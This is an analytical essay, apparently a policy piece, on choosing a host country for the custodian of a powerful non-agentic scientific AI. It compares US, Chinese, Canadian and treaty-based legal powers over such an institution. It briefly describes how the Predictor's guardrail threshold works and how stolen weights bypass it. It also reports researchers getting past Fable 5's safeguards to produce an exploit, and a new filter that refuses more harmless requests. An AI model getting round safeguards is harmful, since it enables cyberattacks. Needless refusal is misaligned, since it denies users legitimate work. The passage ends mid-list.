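# Choosing a host country for the custodian of a powerful scientific AI

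## What a custodian holds and what its seat decides

A custodian is an institution that holds an AI system, runs it and decides who may use it. Commercial laboratories do all of this for their own models. For advanced AI in science, some researchers and governments would prefer a nonprofit or a body that several states own together, and either would need a host country. The choice matters because a government can order an institution on its soil to hand over what it holds. Governments elsewhere can instead cut the institution off from banks and suppliers, or steal from it.

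### A predictor without goals

Many of today's leading AI systems can work as agents: given an aim, they plan and take steps towards it. A non-agentic scientific AI is a system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is trying to build one under the name Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how its core, the Predictor, should work. A user supplies a statement y and a context x, and the Predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior

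P_n(y | x), where P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n),

which is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from prior beliefs P_0 and updating them on a dataset D_n of n examples.

To keep the Predictor from acquiring goals, the designers want software to rewrite the training texts to distinguish the record of a claim ("this author asserted that the drug works") from the fact ("the drug works"). The Predictor then learns to explain what people say and want, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate it. Training also never rewards the Predictor for anything that happens after it gives an answer, so it would gain nothing from a forecast that influenced events. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance.

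None of this protects anyone from misuse by the person asking the question. A vaccine designer and a weapons designer can both ask how a virus might escape immunity and get equally accurate answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude people who deploy an honest Predictor in harmful ways from their safety argument, and they add that their guarantees do not stop anyone from building the Predictor into an agent. The plain-language summary, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats the caveat about deliberate misuse.

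The design includes a guardrail, a check that runs before an answer goes out. The Predictor estimates the probability p of a specified harm if the system answers and if it stays silent. The guardrail converts both estimates to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if answering raises the log-odds by more than a threshold α. For example, if the estimated chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 with silence and 1 in 100 with an answer, the log-odds rise by about 2.3 (in natural logarithms). The system would withhold that answer if α were 1 but give it if α were 3.

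Somebody has to choose α and the list of harms, and whoever can give orders to that person can change both. The guardrail is a layer around the Predictor, so a thief who copies the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, can run the Predictor without it. A powerful version would therefore need a custodian that lets people put questions to the system without letting them copy its weights.

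Keeping the AI locked up is worthwhile only while nobody can download an equally capable model. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including Bengio, noted in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that some open models trailed closed ones by only about three months in certain capabilities. But they also expected national security agencies to push against open release once models became useful as weapons, which would widen the gap again.

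### What there is to guard

The AI's weights are the most obvious thing a government might want to control, but a working custodian has others, and they need not all be in one country.

| What the custodian holds | What control of it gives | Whose law can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The whole system, in a form that copies perfectly | The country where the storage stands, and the home country of any firm that runs it |
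| Computers | Power to stop the system, or to watch it run | The country of the data centre, the owner's home country, and the countries that license exports of chips |
| Query records | Knowledge of what scientists, firms and governments are working on | The country of storage, and often the users' own countries |
| Staff | Passwords, know-how and cooperation | The country where they work, and the country of their passport |
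| Money | Power to keep the institution going or let it starve | The countries of its banks and donors, and of the currency it pays in |

A custodian might register in Zurich, rent machines in Norway from an American firm, employ engineers with Indian and French passports and keep its reserves in dollars. Five countries would then have some legal power over it. The Swiss seat would determine which legislature writes the rules for its charter, which courts can give orders to its directors and which authority can dissolve it. An American court could still make demands of the firm that owns the machines.

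### Seat, host and immunity

An institution's seat is the country under whose law it exists. A host state is any country where the institution has its seat or facilities, so an institution with one seat can have several hosts. An ordinary company or charity may fight a government order in court, but it must obey if it loses.

An international organization, by contrast, is created by states through a treaty. It has its own legal personality, so it can own property, sign contracts and bring claims without being a company of any country. It still needs land, electricity and a telephone line from a host country, and it signs a host-state agreement with that country setting out its privileges and immunities. Immunity exempts the organization from a country's courts and enforcement measures, so a judge may not order it to pay or to hand something over. Inviolability means that police and officials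 may not enter its premises or seize its archives without its consent. CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, has a treaty status of this sort. A state that has not agreed to such protections might not consider itself bound by them.

The four candidate seats are Canada, Switzerland, a treaty-based organization, and a great power, meaning the United States or China. In Canada, the custodian would most naturally be a domestic nonprofit under Canadian law, and the country's largest neighbour and ally is the United States. Switzerland offers permanent neutrality, a standing commitment to stay out of wars between other states. A treaty-based organization would bring immunities. The United States and China together have most of the world's computing (about 75 and 15 per cent respectively, according to Abecassis and colleagues), but they also have the strongest means of taking the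 system for themselves. This list mixes choices of territory with a choice of legal form, since a treaty organization also needs a host country, which could be Switzerland or Canada.

What a government can do to the custodian takes three main forms:

- Compulsion is any legal order or threat by which a state makes the institution hand over, change, run or stop its system. It works best where the state has territory, courts and police, though an order to a foreign supplier can have the same effect.
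- Sanctions are prohibitions on dealing with the institution or its staff. The state that imposes them needs no presence in the host country, as officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague have learned from the United States.
- Espionage is secret access to the weights, the queries or the people. It asks for no one's consent, and the custodian may never find out.

Sanctions, espionage and orders to change the system differ in the damage they do as well as in their method. Sanctions can halt the system, but they do not give the sanctioning state a copy of it. Espionage may leave the custodian running as before while someone else holds a copy that nobody can recall. An order to change the system is arguably worse for users than either if the custodian is also ordered to keep quiet, because they would keep using the system without knowing that a government had reset its guardrail.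 A seat that lowers one of these risks may leave the others unchanged, or even raise them.

### LawZero and "Canadian terms"

LawZero is the closest current example. According to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025), it began with US$30 million from philanthropists and a team of more than 15 researchers. LawZero said at its launch that its nonprofit structure would keep it "insulated from market and government pressures", which it saw as a danger to AI safety.

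On 16 September 2026, at the ALL IN conference in Montréal, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million in funding for LawZero, several times the sum it had started with. LawZero said it would use the money to enlarge its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada with the Canadian firms Hypertec and 5C. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, said the investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". His German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of "strengthening our technological sovereignty", and Bengio welcomed the gain in sovereignty for both countries.

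BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, printed Solomon's remark and the claim of insulation in the same short article. The two do not flatly contradict each other. Solomon may have had jobs, data centres and expertise in mind when he spoke of Canadian terms, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Ottawa or Berlin has asked for control of the research. But the wish for national capability is sincere and older than the grant. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) records that the two governments signed a declaration of intent on "secure, resilient and sovereign AI capabilities" in February 2026. Solomon had also said, in The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, that Canada needs its own infrastructure for safety research. A government that pays for a sovereign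 capability will probably expect some say over it in a crisis.

Nonprofit status gives a custodian a good deal of protection from the market, since it has no shareholders to demand a quick product, but very little from a government. A Canadian nonprofit is a legal person under Canadian law, and a court order binds it just as it would a company. On its home page, LawZero claims insulation only from market pressures. Its board gives some protection against informal government pressure. The members LawZero named in January 2026 include a former justice of the California Supreme Court and a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce, and a former prime minister of Sweden joined its advisory council. People of that standing can refuse a minister's informal request, but they must still obey a valid statute.

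The institution's assets are already subject to more than one country's laws. Its seat is in Montréal and its dedicated computers will be in Canada, but its Berlin staff will work under German law. Its backers include the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the chip designer Nvidia, all American, and some donations reach it through a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

LawZero, however, is a research body and not yet the custodian of a dangerous system. One paper listed on its *Research* page reports tests of whether open language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. Scientist AI is still under construction, and Bengio and colleagues give requirements but no completed algorithm for the step that separates claims from facts. The case is instructive because LawZero is settling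 its seat, computers and funders before it has anything that a foreign intelligence service would badly want to steal.

### What earlier proposals say about location

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further than any other proposal in concentrating AI in one place, and it is one of the few to say where that place should be. It proposes a single, highly secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would enforce the monopoly by having cloud providers block every other training run above a set amount of computation (the paper suggests 10²⁴ operations). The site would have isolated networks, biometric locks and researchers working in separate compartments. The paper devotes one sentence to location, calling for a "geopolitically and geographically neutral and secure location". A footnote offers Singapore as an example because of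 its technological expertise, technocratic government, stability and good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

These are sensible reasons, but good relations give the facility no legal protection if they sour. Hausenloy and colleagues also don't discuss what the host itself could demand, even though their security plan depends heavily on the host. They want secrecy agreements enforced by imprisonment, which only a state can impose. Strict background checks on staff would presumably need the host's police and intelligence files. A facility that depends on its host to vet and jail its scientists is not on neutral ground in any strong sense, whichever country hosts it. The paper also allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead of the single site, with some loss of security and control.

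Since then many people have proposed a "CERN for AI", but they mean different things by it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, asked whether CERN's example could give AI governance a setting of "depoliticized cooperation". The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a cooperative megaproject that would bring frontier training runs into one facility, supervised by a separate international agency. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank International Centre for Future Generations, criticizes earlier proposals for focusing too narrowly on AI in science and academia. It calls for a European institute that produces world-leading trustworthy models, with a large market share as one of the goals. A body that builds commercially valuable models would tempt its host far more than one that does pure research.

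Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is at the great-power end of the range. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarizes Belfield's four proposed institutions: national rules that scale with computing power, an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and an American-led partnership of governments and companies to develop frontier AI. American leadership makes an American site likely, though it does not strictly require one.

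Even scholars who compare institutions pay little attention to the seat. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a proposed new international body for AI, classifies fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions by how they admit members, how they are organized and what they prioritize, but does not treat the host country as a separate category.

Abecassis and colleagues come closer to the problem. They propose that "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent but too little scale to keep up alone, build models together in a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. They name no host and leave such details open to avoid pre-empting the sovereign choices of the founding members. Their one rule that bears on location is that the partnership should use as little computing as possible in non-member states or under foreign ownership,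 because a foreign provider might tamper with a model, fail to keep its data secure or cut off access in a political quarrel. The rule does not address pressure from the member state that hosts the facility.

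## What a great power can demand from an institution on its soil

The United States and China could each offer a custodian more computing than any other host. Both also have laws that let officials order an institution on their territory to serve the state. The American powers are spread over statutes with different purposes, and a custodian could challenge most of them in court. China relies on a few broad duties to cooperate.

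| Power | Who uses it | What it can require | Secrecy | Way to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (US, 1950) | The President, through federal departments | Acceptance of government orders, ahead of other customers' | No general gag, though officials can classify a contract | Federal court |
| Surveillance order (US, 1978 act) | A special court, at the government's request | A target's communications, and technical help in collecting them | Normal | The same court, then a special appeals court |
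| National security letter (US) | The FBI, without a judge | Names, addresses and billing records, but not the content of messages | Yes, if the FBI certifies that disclosure would do harm | Federal court |
| Invention secrecy order (US, 1951 act) | The patent office, at a defence agency's request | Silence about an invention in a patent application | The order itself forbids disclosure | Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, or a claim for compensation |
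| Supply chain designation (US) | The Secretary of Defense, among others | Removal of a supplier from sensitive government work | Officials can withhold their reasons | Federal court |
| "Is informed" letter (US export law) | The Commerce Department | A licence before a named kind of export | The letter goes privately to one company | Federal court, on narrow grounds |
| National Intelligence Law (China, 2017) | Civilian and military intelligence agencies | Support, assistance and cooperation | The law imposes a duty of secrecy | Complaint to a higher authority |
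| Data Security Law (China, 2021) | Police, state security and regulators | Access to data, and approval before any goes to a foreign court | At the agencies' discretion | Very limited, since security reviews are final |

### Orders to work for the government

Congress passed the Defense Production Act at the start of the Korean War so that the military would not have to wait for steel. It lets the President make a company accept a government order and fill it before anyone else's. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A company that obeys is not liable for contracts it breaks as a result, so scientists who lost their time on a custodian's machines would probably have no claim for damages.

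It is less clear whether the act could make a custodian change its system. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A custodian could argue that an AI without its guardrail is a product it has never offered. The government could answer that the product is the same and only a setting differs. That answer would have some force if the guardrail were like Scientist AI's, which officials could loosen by raising α.

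The closest precedent for an order to rewrite software dates from February 2016, when a federal magistrate judge used the All Writs Act of 1789 to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused and challenged the order in court. The FBI dropped its request the next month after finding another way into the phone, so the higher courts never decided whether the order was lawful.

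### Orders that come with a gag

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a court that hears government requests in secret. The court can order a communications provider to hand over a suspected foreign agent's messages and keep the order secret. Section 702 of the act allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. In 2024 Congress extended section 702 to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A custodian that answers questions from scientists overseas would probably count as such a provider.

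Yahoo challenged an earlier version of this programme in court in 2007 and 2008 and lost. The government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not learn until 2013 that Yahoo was the company in the case.

National security letters give the FBI less information but don't require a judge's approval. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received one in 2004 and could not publicly disclose its full demands until 2015. A custodian's account records alone could be sensitive, because a list of users with dates shows which laboratories rely on the system and when their interest rises, even if the FBI never reads their questions.

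Invention secrecy orders matter more for what the AI discovers than for the AI itself. When someone applies for an American patent, a defence agency can ask the patent office to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, the office can renew it, and an inventor who publishes anyway risks two years in prison. If the custodian doesn't apply for patents on its own system, officials have little to act on under this law. But a chemist who finds a new compound with the AI's help and tries to patent it could be ordered to keep it secret, and the custodian might never learn why.

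### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also put pressure on an institution through what it buys. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, put heavy pressure of this kind on Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background, which was mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and had no technical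 means of stopping a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for new terms that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats conflict, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the government to buy and too important to do without.

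Anthropic still refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The law Hegseth later cited, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, is much narrower than that. It lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems when an adversary might sabotage them. He must first determine in writing that milder measures would not be enough, and tell Congress which ones he considered. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, and it was dated after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic did not see the memo until it sued. The day after the designation became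 final, Michael wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Section 3252 bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision, although Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argued that Anthropic had several ways round the bar. The case went ahead, and the *Preliminary Injunction Order* of the US District Court for the Northern District of California restrained the agencies while it ran. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, finding that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process beforehand and broken the statute. Michael had warned of hidden backdoors, but the government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it.

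Anthropic lost its other case. The department had also designated it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and a company can challenge that kind of exclusion only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

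The two courts disagreed mainly about what a supply chain risk is. Lin applied a definition that refers to sabotage by an adversary, and she saw no sign of any. The D.C. Circuit majority thought motive was irrelevant under the 2018 act. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that what mattered was "what Anthropic does". Here, that meant training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

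The ruling may not stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

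A custodian that sold nothing to the military could ignore much of this, since the surviving designation covers only defence work. Hegseth's wider ban would have been harder to ignore, because the largest American cloud companies all have military contracts and a custodian that rented their machines could have lost access to them overnight. Lin held that the ban had no basis in the statute, which offers some reassurance. The appeals court's reasoning is still a problem for any custodian, because a guardrail that refuses some questions is the kind of built-in restriction that the majority counted as a risk.

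The government did not get what it had asked for either. The designation cost Anthropic business, but it did not remove the two limits or give the military a version of Claude that Anthropic had refused to build.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a model offline. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and had released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using either model and gave no details of the security concern. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality,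 it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to the legal website Just Security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

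Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the authority plausible on its face. Weights are technology in the ordinary sense of export law, so the government can probably stop a company from giving them to a foreigner. Asking a model questions over the internet is different because the user never receives the weights, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and under its guidance, merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The government might reply that a determined user can train a copycat model on the answers. The essay responds that people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

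One litigant sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, before any court had settled the matter. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision to impose these controls and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

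The two sides disagree about whether the danger was real. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had it find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same exploit. According to the former White House adviser David Sacks, whom Rozenshtein cites for the government's side, the method made a cyber weapon workable and Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its version, but its comparison with other models is specific enough for outsiders to check.

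Access came back after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, accepting that it would also refuse harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable future models, staff to work with government testers and a share of its computing power. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

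In February the government had wanted fewer limits on Claude for its own use, but in June it wanted tighter limits for the public. Each demand may have been defensible, but together they suggest that an American custodian should expect pressure both to loosen and to tighten its guardrail. The June order is the more serious precedent for an international institution because it applied to foreigners, took effect within hours and ended through negotiation. Under such an order, a custodian with scientists and engineers from thirty countries would have lost most of its users and many of the people able to fix the fault.

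### China's duty to cooperate

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Other articles let intelligence officers, with internal approval, enter restricted premises, read files, and take over communications equipment and buildings when the work requires it. People who obstruct the officers can be detained.

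Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 adds. Read narrowly, "in accordance with the law" means that agencies need a more specific power before they can make a particular demand, and another article requires them to respect individual rights. A custodian would still need someone to enforce this reading. It would have a legal right to complain to a higher authority, but Chinese courts cannot hear suits over acts of state such as defence and diplomacy. Agencies can also impose secrecy, so there is little public record of how they use these powers. An American company is also unlikely to defeat a secret order, but Lin's ruling against the President and the defence secretary has no obvious Chinese counterpart.

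China's Data Security Law obliges organizations to hand over data when police or state security officers need it for national security or a criminal case. It also forbids them to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval. The second rule would partly benefit a custodian in Shanghai, which could cite it in response to an American subpoena, but it would also hinder foreign member states that wanted to inspect the custodian's records. Regulators must also approve the export of data they classify as important, and an audit log from a powerful scientific AI could easily qualify.

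China also regulates what AI systems may tell people. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services open to the mainland public to uphold "core socialist values". The rules don't apply to a laboratory that keeps its system for internal research, but they might apply to a custodian that served Chinese scientists at large. It would be hard to make a Predictor trained to tell facts from claims comply with such a requirement.

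### What a treaty adds in New York and Shanghai

An international organization would be formally exempt from most of these orders, since its host would have agreed not to issue them. The United Nations in New York is the best test of how well a great power keeps such a promise.

Under the UN's 1947 headquarters agreement with the United States, American officials may not enter the headquarters district without the Secretary-General's consent. They must give the UN's need for electricity, water and telephones the same priority as that of essential US agencies, a protection that would be useful to anyone running a data centre. They must not impede travel by delegates and others on UN business, and must promptly issue the visas they need. Either side can take a dispute to a panel of three arbitrators. But when Congress approved the agreement, it added that nothing in the agreement should weaken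 the country's right to protect its security, and the UN and Washington have argued about the effect of those words ever since.

In December 1987 Congress passed an act to close the office of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which had observer status at the UN. The UN asked for arbitration, and the United States declined. In April 1988 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the United States had a duty to arbitrate, but the court could not force it to. The office stayed open because a federal court in New York held in June that Congress had not clearly meant to override the UN Headquarters Agreement, and the government chose not to appeal.

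Later that year the State Department refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, who wanted to address the General Assembly. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva in December and heard him there. In August 2025 the United States denied and revoked visas for officials of the PLO and the Palestinian Authority, and the Assembly voted to let the Authority's president, Mahmoud Abbas, speak by video.

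Washington never sent police into the building in these disputes. It used its control of the border, which no treaty had taken away in practice. The UN could work around this because a speech can be given in Geneva or by video. A custodian would find a refused visa harder to work around if it kept out an inspector from a member state or one of the few engineers who could restart the system. The 1988 court case also offers limited reassurance, because the judge left Congress free to override the agreement with a more explicit law.

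An organization protected only by statute would be even more vulnerable. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 allows the President to withdraw privileges granted under it. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the act gives organizations only as much immunity as foreign governments have, so they can generally be sued over their commercial activities. If a custodian charged companies for answers, that might count as commercial activity.

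In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government tentatively chose Shanghai as its seat. China presented it as a forum for cooperation and rules, so its host-state agreement might not mention model weights at all. Shanghai already hosts the New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded, under an agreement with the Chinese government. That agreement is a precedent for the legal form, but an AI would tempt a host more than a bank's files do. A custodian in Shanghai would need explicit wording that its archives include weights and query records wherever it stores them, and that Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law does not apply to what its Chinese staff learn at work.

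Even a well-worded treaty with a great power would be hard to enforce. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and each can veto a Security Council measure to enforce a judgment against it. A treaty still has value because it makes a breach visible and embarrassing, and because it gives the host's own courts something to apply. In 1988, for example, a US federal court relied on the UN Headquarters Agreement when it stopped the government from closing the PLO's observer mission. But the host is much less likely to keep the treaty if it decides that the AI is vital to its security.

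### The case for a great-power host

Despite these drawbacks, being based in one of the two countries has advantages. They have most of the world's computing, so a custodian elsewhere might wait years for machines that an American one could rent this month. It would also struggle to raise as much money. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic alone was worth several times what LawZero had at its launch.

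A great power can also protect a system. Few small states could vet staff as thoroughly as the Pentagon vetted Anthropic over 18 months, or test an AI's safeguards with specialists who know how foreign hackers work. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined Fable's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged them extraordinarily strong.

A great power would also have less reason to steal from or sanction a custodian on its own soil. A custodian in a small country has to worry that both Washington and Beijing will do so, because neither can simply give it orders. One in Virginia or Shanghai would have less to fear from its host, which could read the query records by legal means and would hurt itself by sanctioning its own asset. If theft by a great power is the worst outcome, this is a serious argument for choosing one as host, since it replaces the threat of covert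 theft by that government with visible legal demands that the government sometimes has to justify in court.

Chinese officials would reasonably see a powerful AI in Virginia as an American asset, whatever its charter promised, and would try harder to copy or disable it. American officials would think the same of one in Shanghai. Scientists in third countries would also have doubts after June 2026, when Anthropic's foreign users lost access to Fable in one evening because of their nationality. Hosting the AI in a great power is therefore easiest to defend if it mainly serves the host's own researchers. If it is meant to serve everyone, supporters of that location would have to explain why the next order would not cut off foreigners.

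## Canada as host, and the reach of the United States

LawZero is already in Canada, a rich democracy with independent courts and strong AI research. The country looks like an obvious compromise for anyone who distrusts both the American and Chinese governments. A custodian there would answer to the Canadian government, but that government has to consider American wishes even when no treaty obliges it to, because Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024.

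### What Ottawa can order today

Canadian police can ask a judge for a production order, which makes a person or institution hand over documents or data. A judge who grants a warrant can also order others to help carry it out. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) gets its warrants from Federal Court judges who sit in private. A custodian would have to obey these orders, as a bank or university does. Most of the orders would probably concern its query records.

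Canada's Defence Production Act shares its name with the American law but is mainly about purchasing. It lets the responsible minister buy, store and produce defence supplies, and gives the minister a broad duty to mobilize industry for defence. It also forbids people to possess, examine or transfer "controlled goods", mostly military items and the technology behind them, unless they are registered or exempt. A general scientific AI isn't obviously a controlled good. If Ottawa added powerful models to the list of controlled goods, the custodian would have to run security assessments on its staff, and many foreign engineers would need individual permission to work there.

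The Emergencies Act of 1988 goes much further. It lets cabinet take control of an industry, appropriate property and authorize searches during an international emergency, which is one that arises from coercion or serious force between countries. Before declaring an emergency, cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that no other Canadian law would be enough. The declaration lapses after 60 days unless cabinet renews it, and Parliament can revoke it. People who suffer losses can claim compensation.

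The federal government first used the act in February 2022, when it declared a public order emergency to end a truckers' protest in Ottawa. Banks froze more than 200 accounts without court orders, and the emergency ended after nine days. In January 2024 a Federal Court judge ruled that the declaration had been unreasonable. A ruling two years late would help a custodian little, because officials would still know what they had learned from the weights, and the ruling could not prove that they had deleted every copy.

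### The lawful-access bill

Ottawa is also seeking new powers over digital services. It introduced the Lawful Access Act on 12 March 2026, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-22* (2026). The bill revives parts of an earlier border bill that met strong opposition. The House of Commons has passed the new bill, and a Senate committee amended it in late November. HeadTopics' *Senate committee amends Liberal lawful access bill C-22 to strengthen privacy safeguards* reports that the bill still needed a final Senate vote and the House's response to the changes.

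Under one part of the bill, police could, with a judge's approval, demand subscriber details from any "person who provides services to the public", a phrase quoted from the bill in Fasken's *The Government of Canada Introduces Bill C-22* (2026). That would include a custodian with outside users. The bill's new demand without a judge is much narrower. It would apply only to telecommunications companies, which would only have to confirm that they serve someone, according to Mondaq's *Bill C‑22*.

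The other part would make companies prepare for such orders. According to CityNews' *MPs get an earful from opponents of ‘lawful access’ bill* (2026), electronic service providers would have to build and maintain the technical means for police and CSIS to obtain communications and information. "Core providers", probably large telephone and satellite companies, would face specific requirements. The government could also make providers keep metadata, which shows who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. The maximum retention period was a year in June and six months by November.

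A custodian is unlikely to be a core provider, but it may well be an electronic service provider. The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, told senators that the latter term is "deliberately broad", according to *Liberal surveillance bill could reach banks, dating apps, AI and more* in Juno News, an outlet hostile to the bill. According to Western Standard's *Justice Centre warns Bill C-22 threatens Canadians’ online privacy*, a lawyer funded by a civil liberties group told the Senate committee that companies would generally have to keep the orders secret and that inspectors could enter business premises without a warrant.

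C-22 concerns information for investigations, and nothing in it obviously lets a minister demand model weights or loosen a guardrail. The greater danger for a custodian is that a permanent channel for the police into its records would give thieves another way in. The government denies that it wants back doors, and the senators proposed a clearer definition of the "systemic vulnerability" that companies would not have to create. More than 20 civil society groups were still calling the bill "an impending catastrophe" in November, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026).

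Signal, the encrypted messaging service, told MPs that it would leave Canada rather than betray its users. The threat is credible because most of Signal's staff and machines are elsewhere. A custodian with its computers in Canada would need months to leave.

### Public money and foreign buyers

The Canadian government can get much of what it wants from a nonprofit without giving orders. Federal funding often comes as a contribution, which carries performance conditions, reporting requirements and a right of audit, and the government can withhold later payments. An institution that has hired researchers in reliance on such money, as LawZero plans to, would find it hard to refuse a new condition partway through the funding period.

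Since 2024, Canada's federal research agencies have refused grants in sensitive fields, including AI, to projects whose researchers have ties to listed foreign institutes, most of them in China, Russia and Iran. These rules govern research grants, so they would not automatically apply to a custodian's users. But if the government attached similar terms to a custodian's funding, scientists at those institutes could lose access without any change in Canadian law.

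Foreign-investment review would mostly help the custodian. Under the Investment Canada Act, cabinet can block or undo a foreign takeover that threatens national security, as it did in 2018 when a Chinese state-owned company tried to buy the construction firm Aecon. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, but the Canadian firms that supply its machines do, so the review could stop a foreign buyer from gaining control of a custodian's data centre. It would not protect the custodian from the Canadian government, which decides which buyers are acceptable.

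### How cabinet grants immunity

A custodian could avoid most of these powers if Canada recognized it as an international organization. The Government of Canada's *Foreign Missions and International Organizations Act* (1991) sets out how this works:

1. At least two states become members. The body must be intergovernmental, but it does not need a founding treaty. The Egmont Group, an association of national financial intelligence units, has no treaty and still has a Canadian order.
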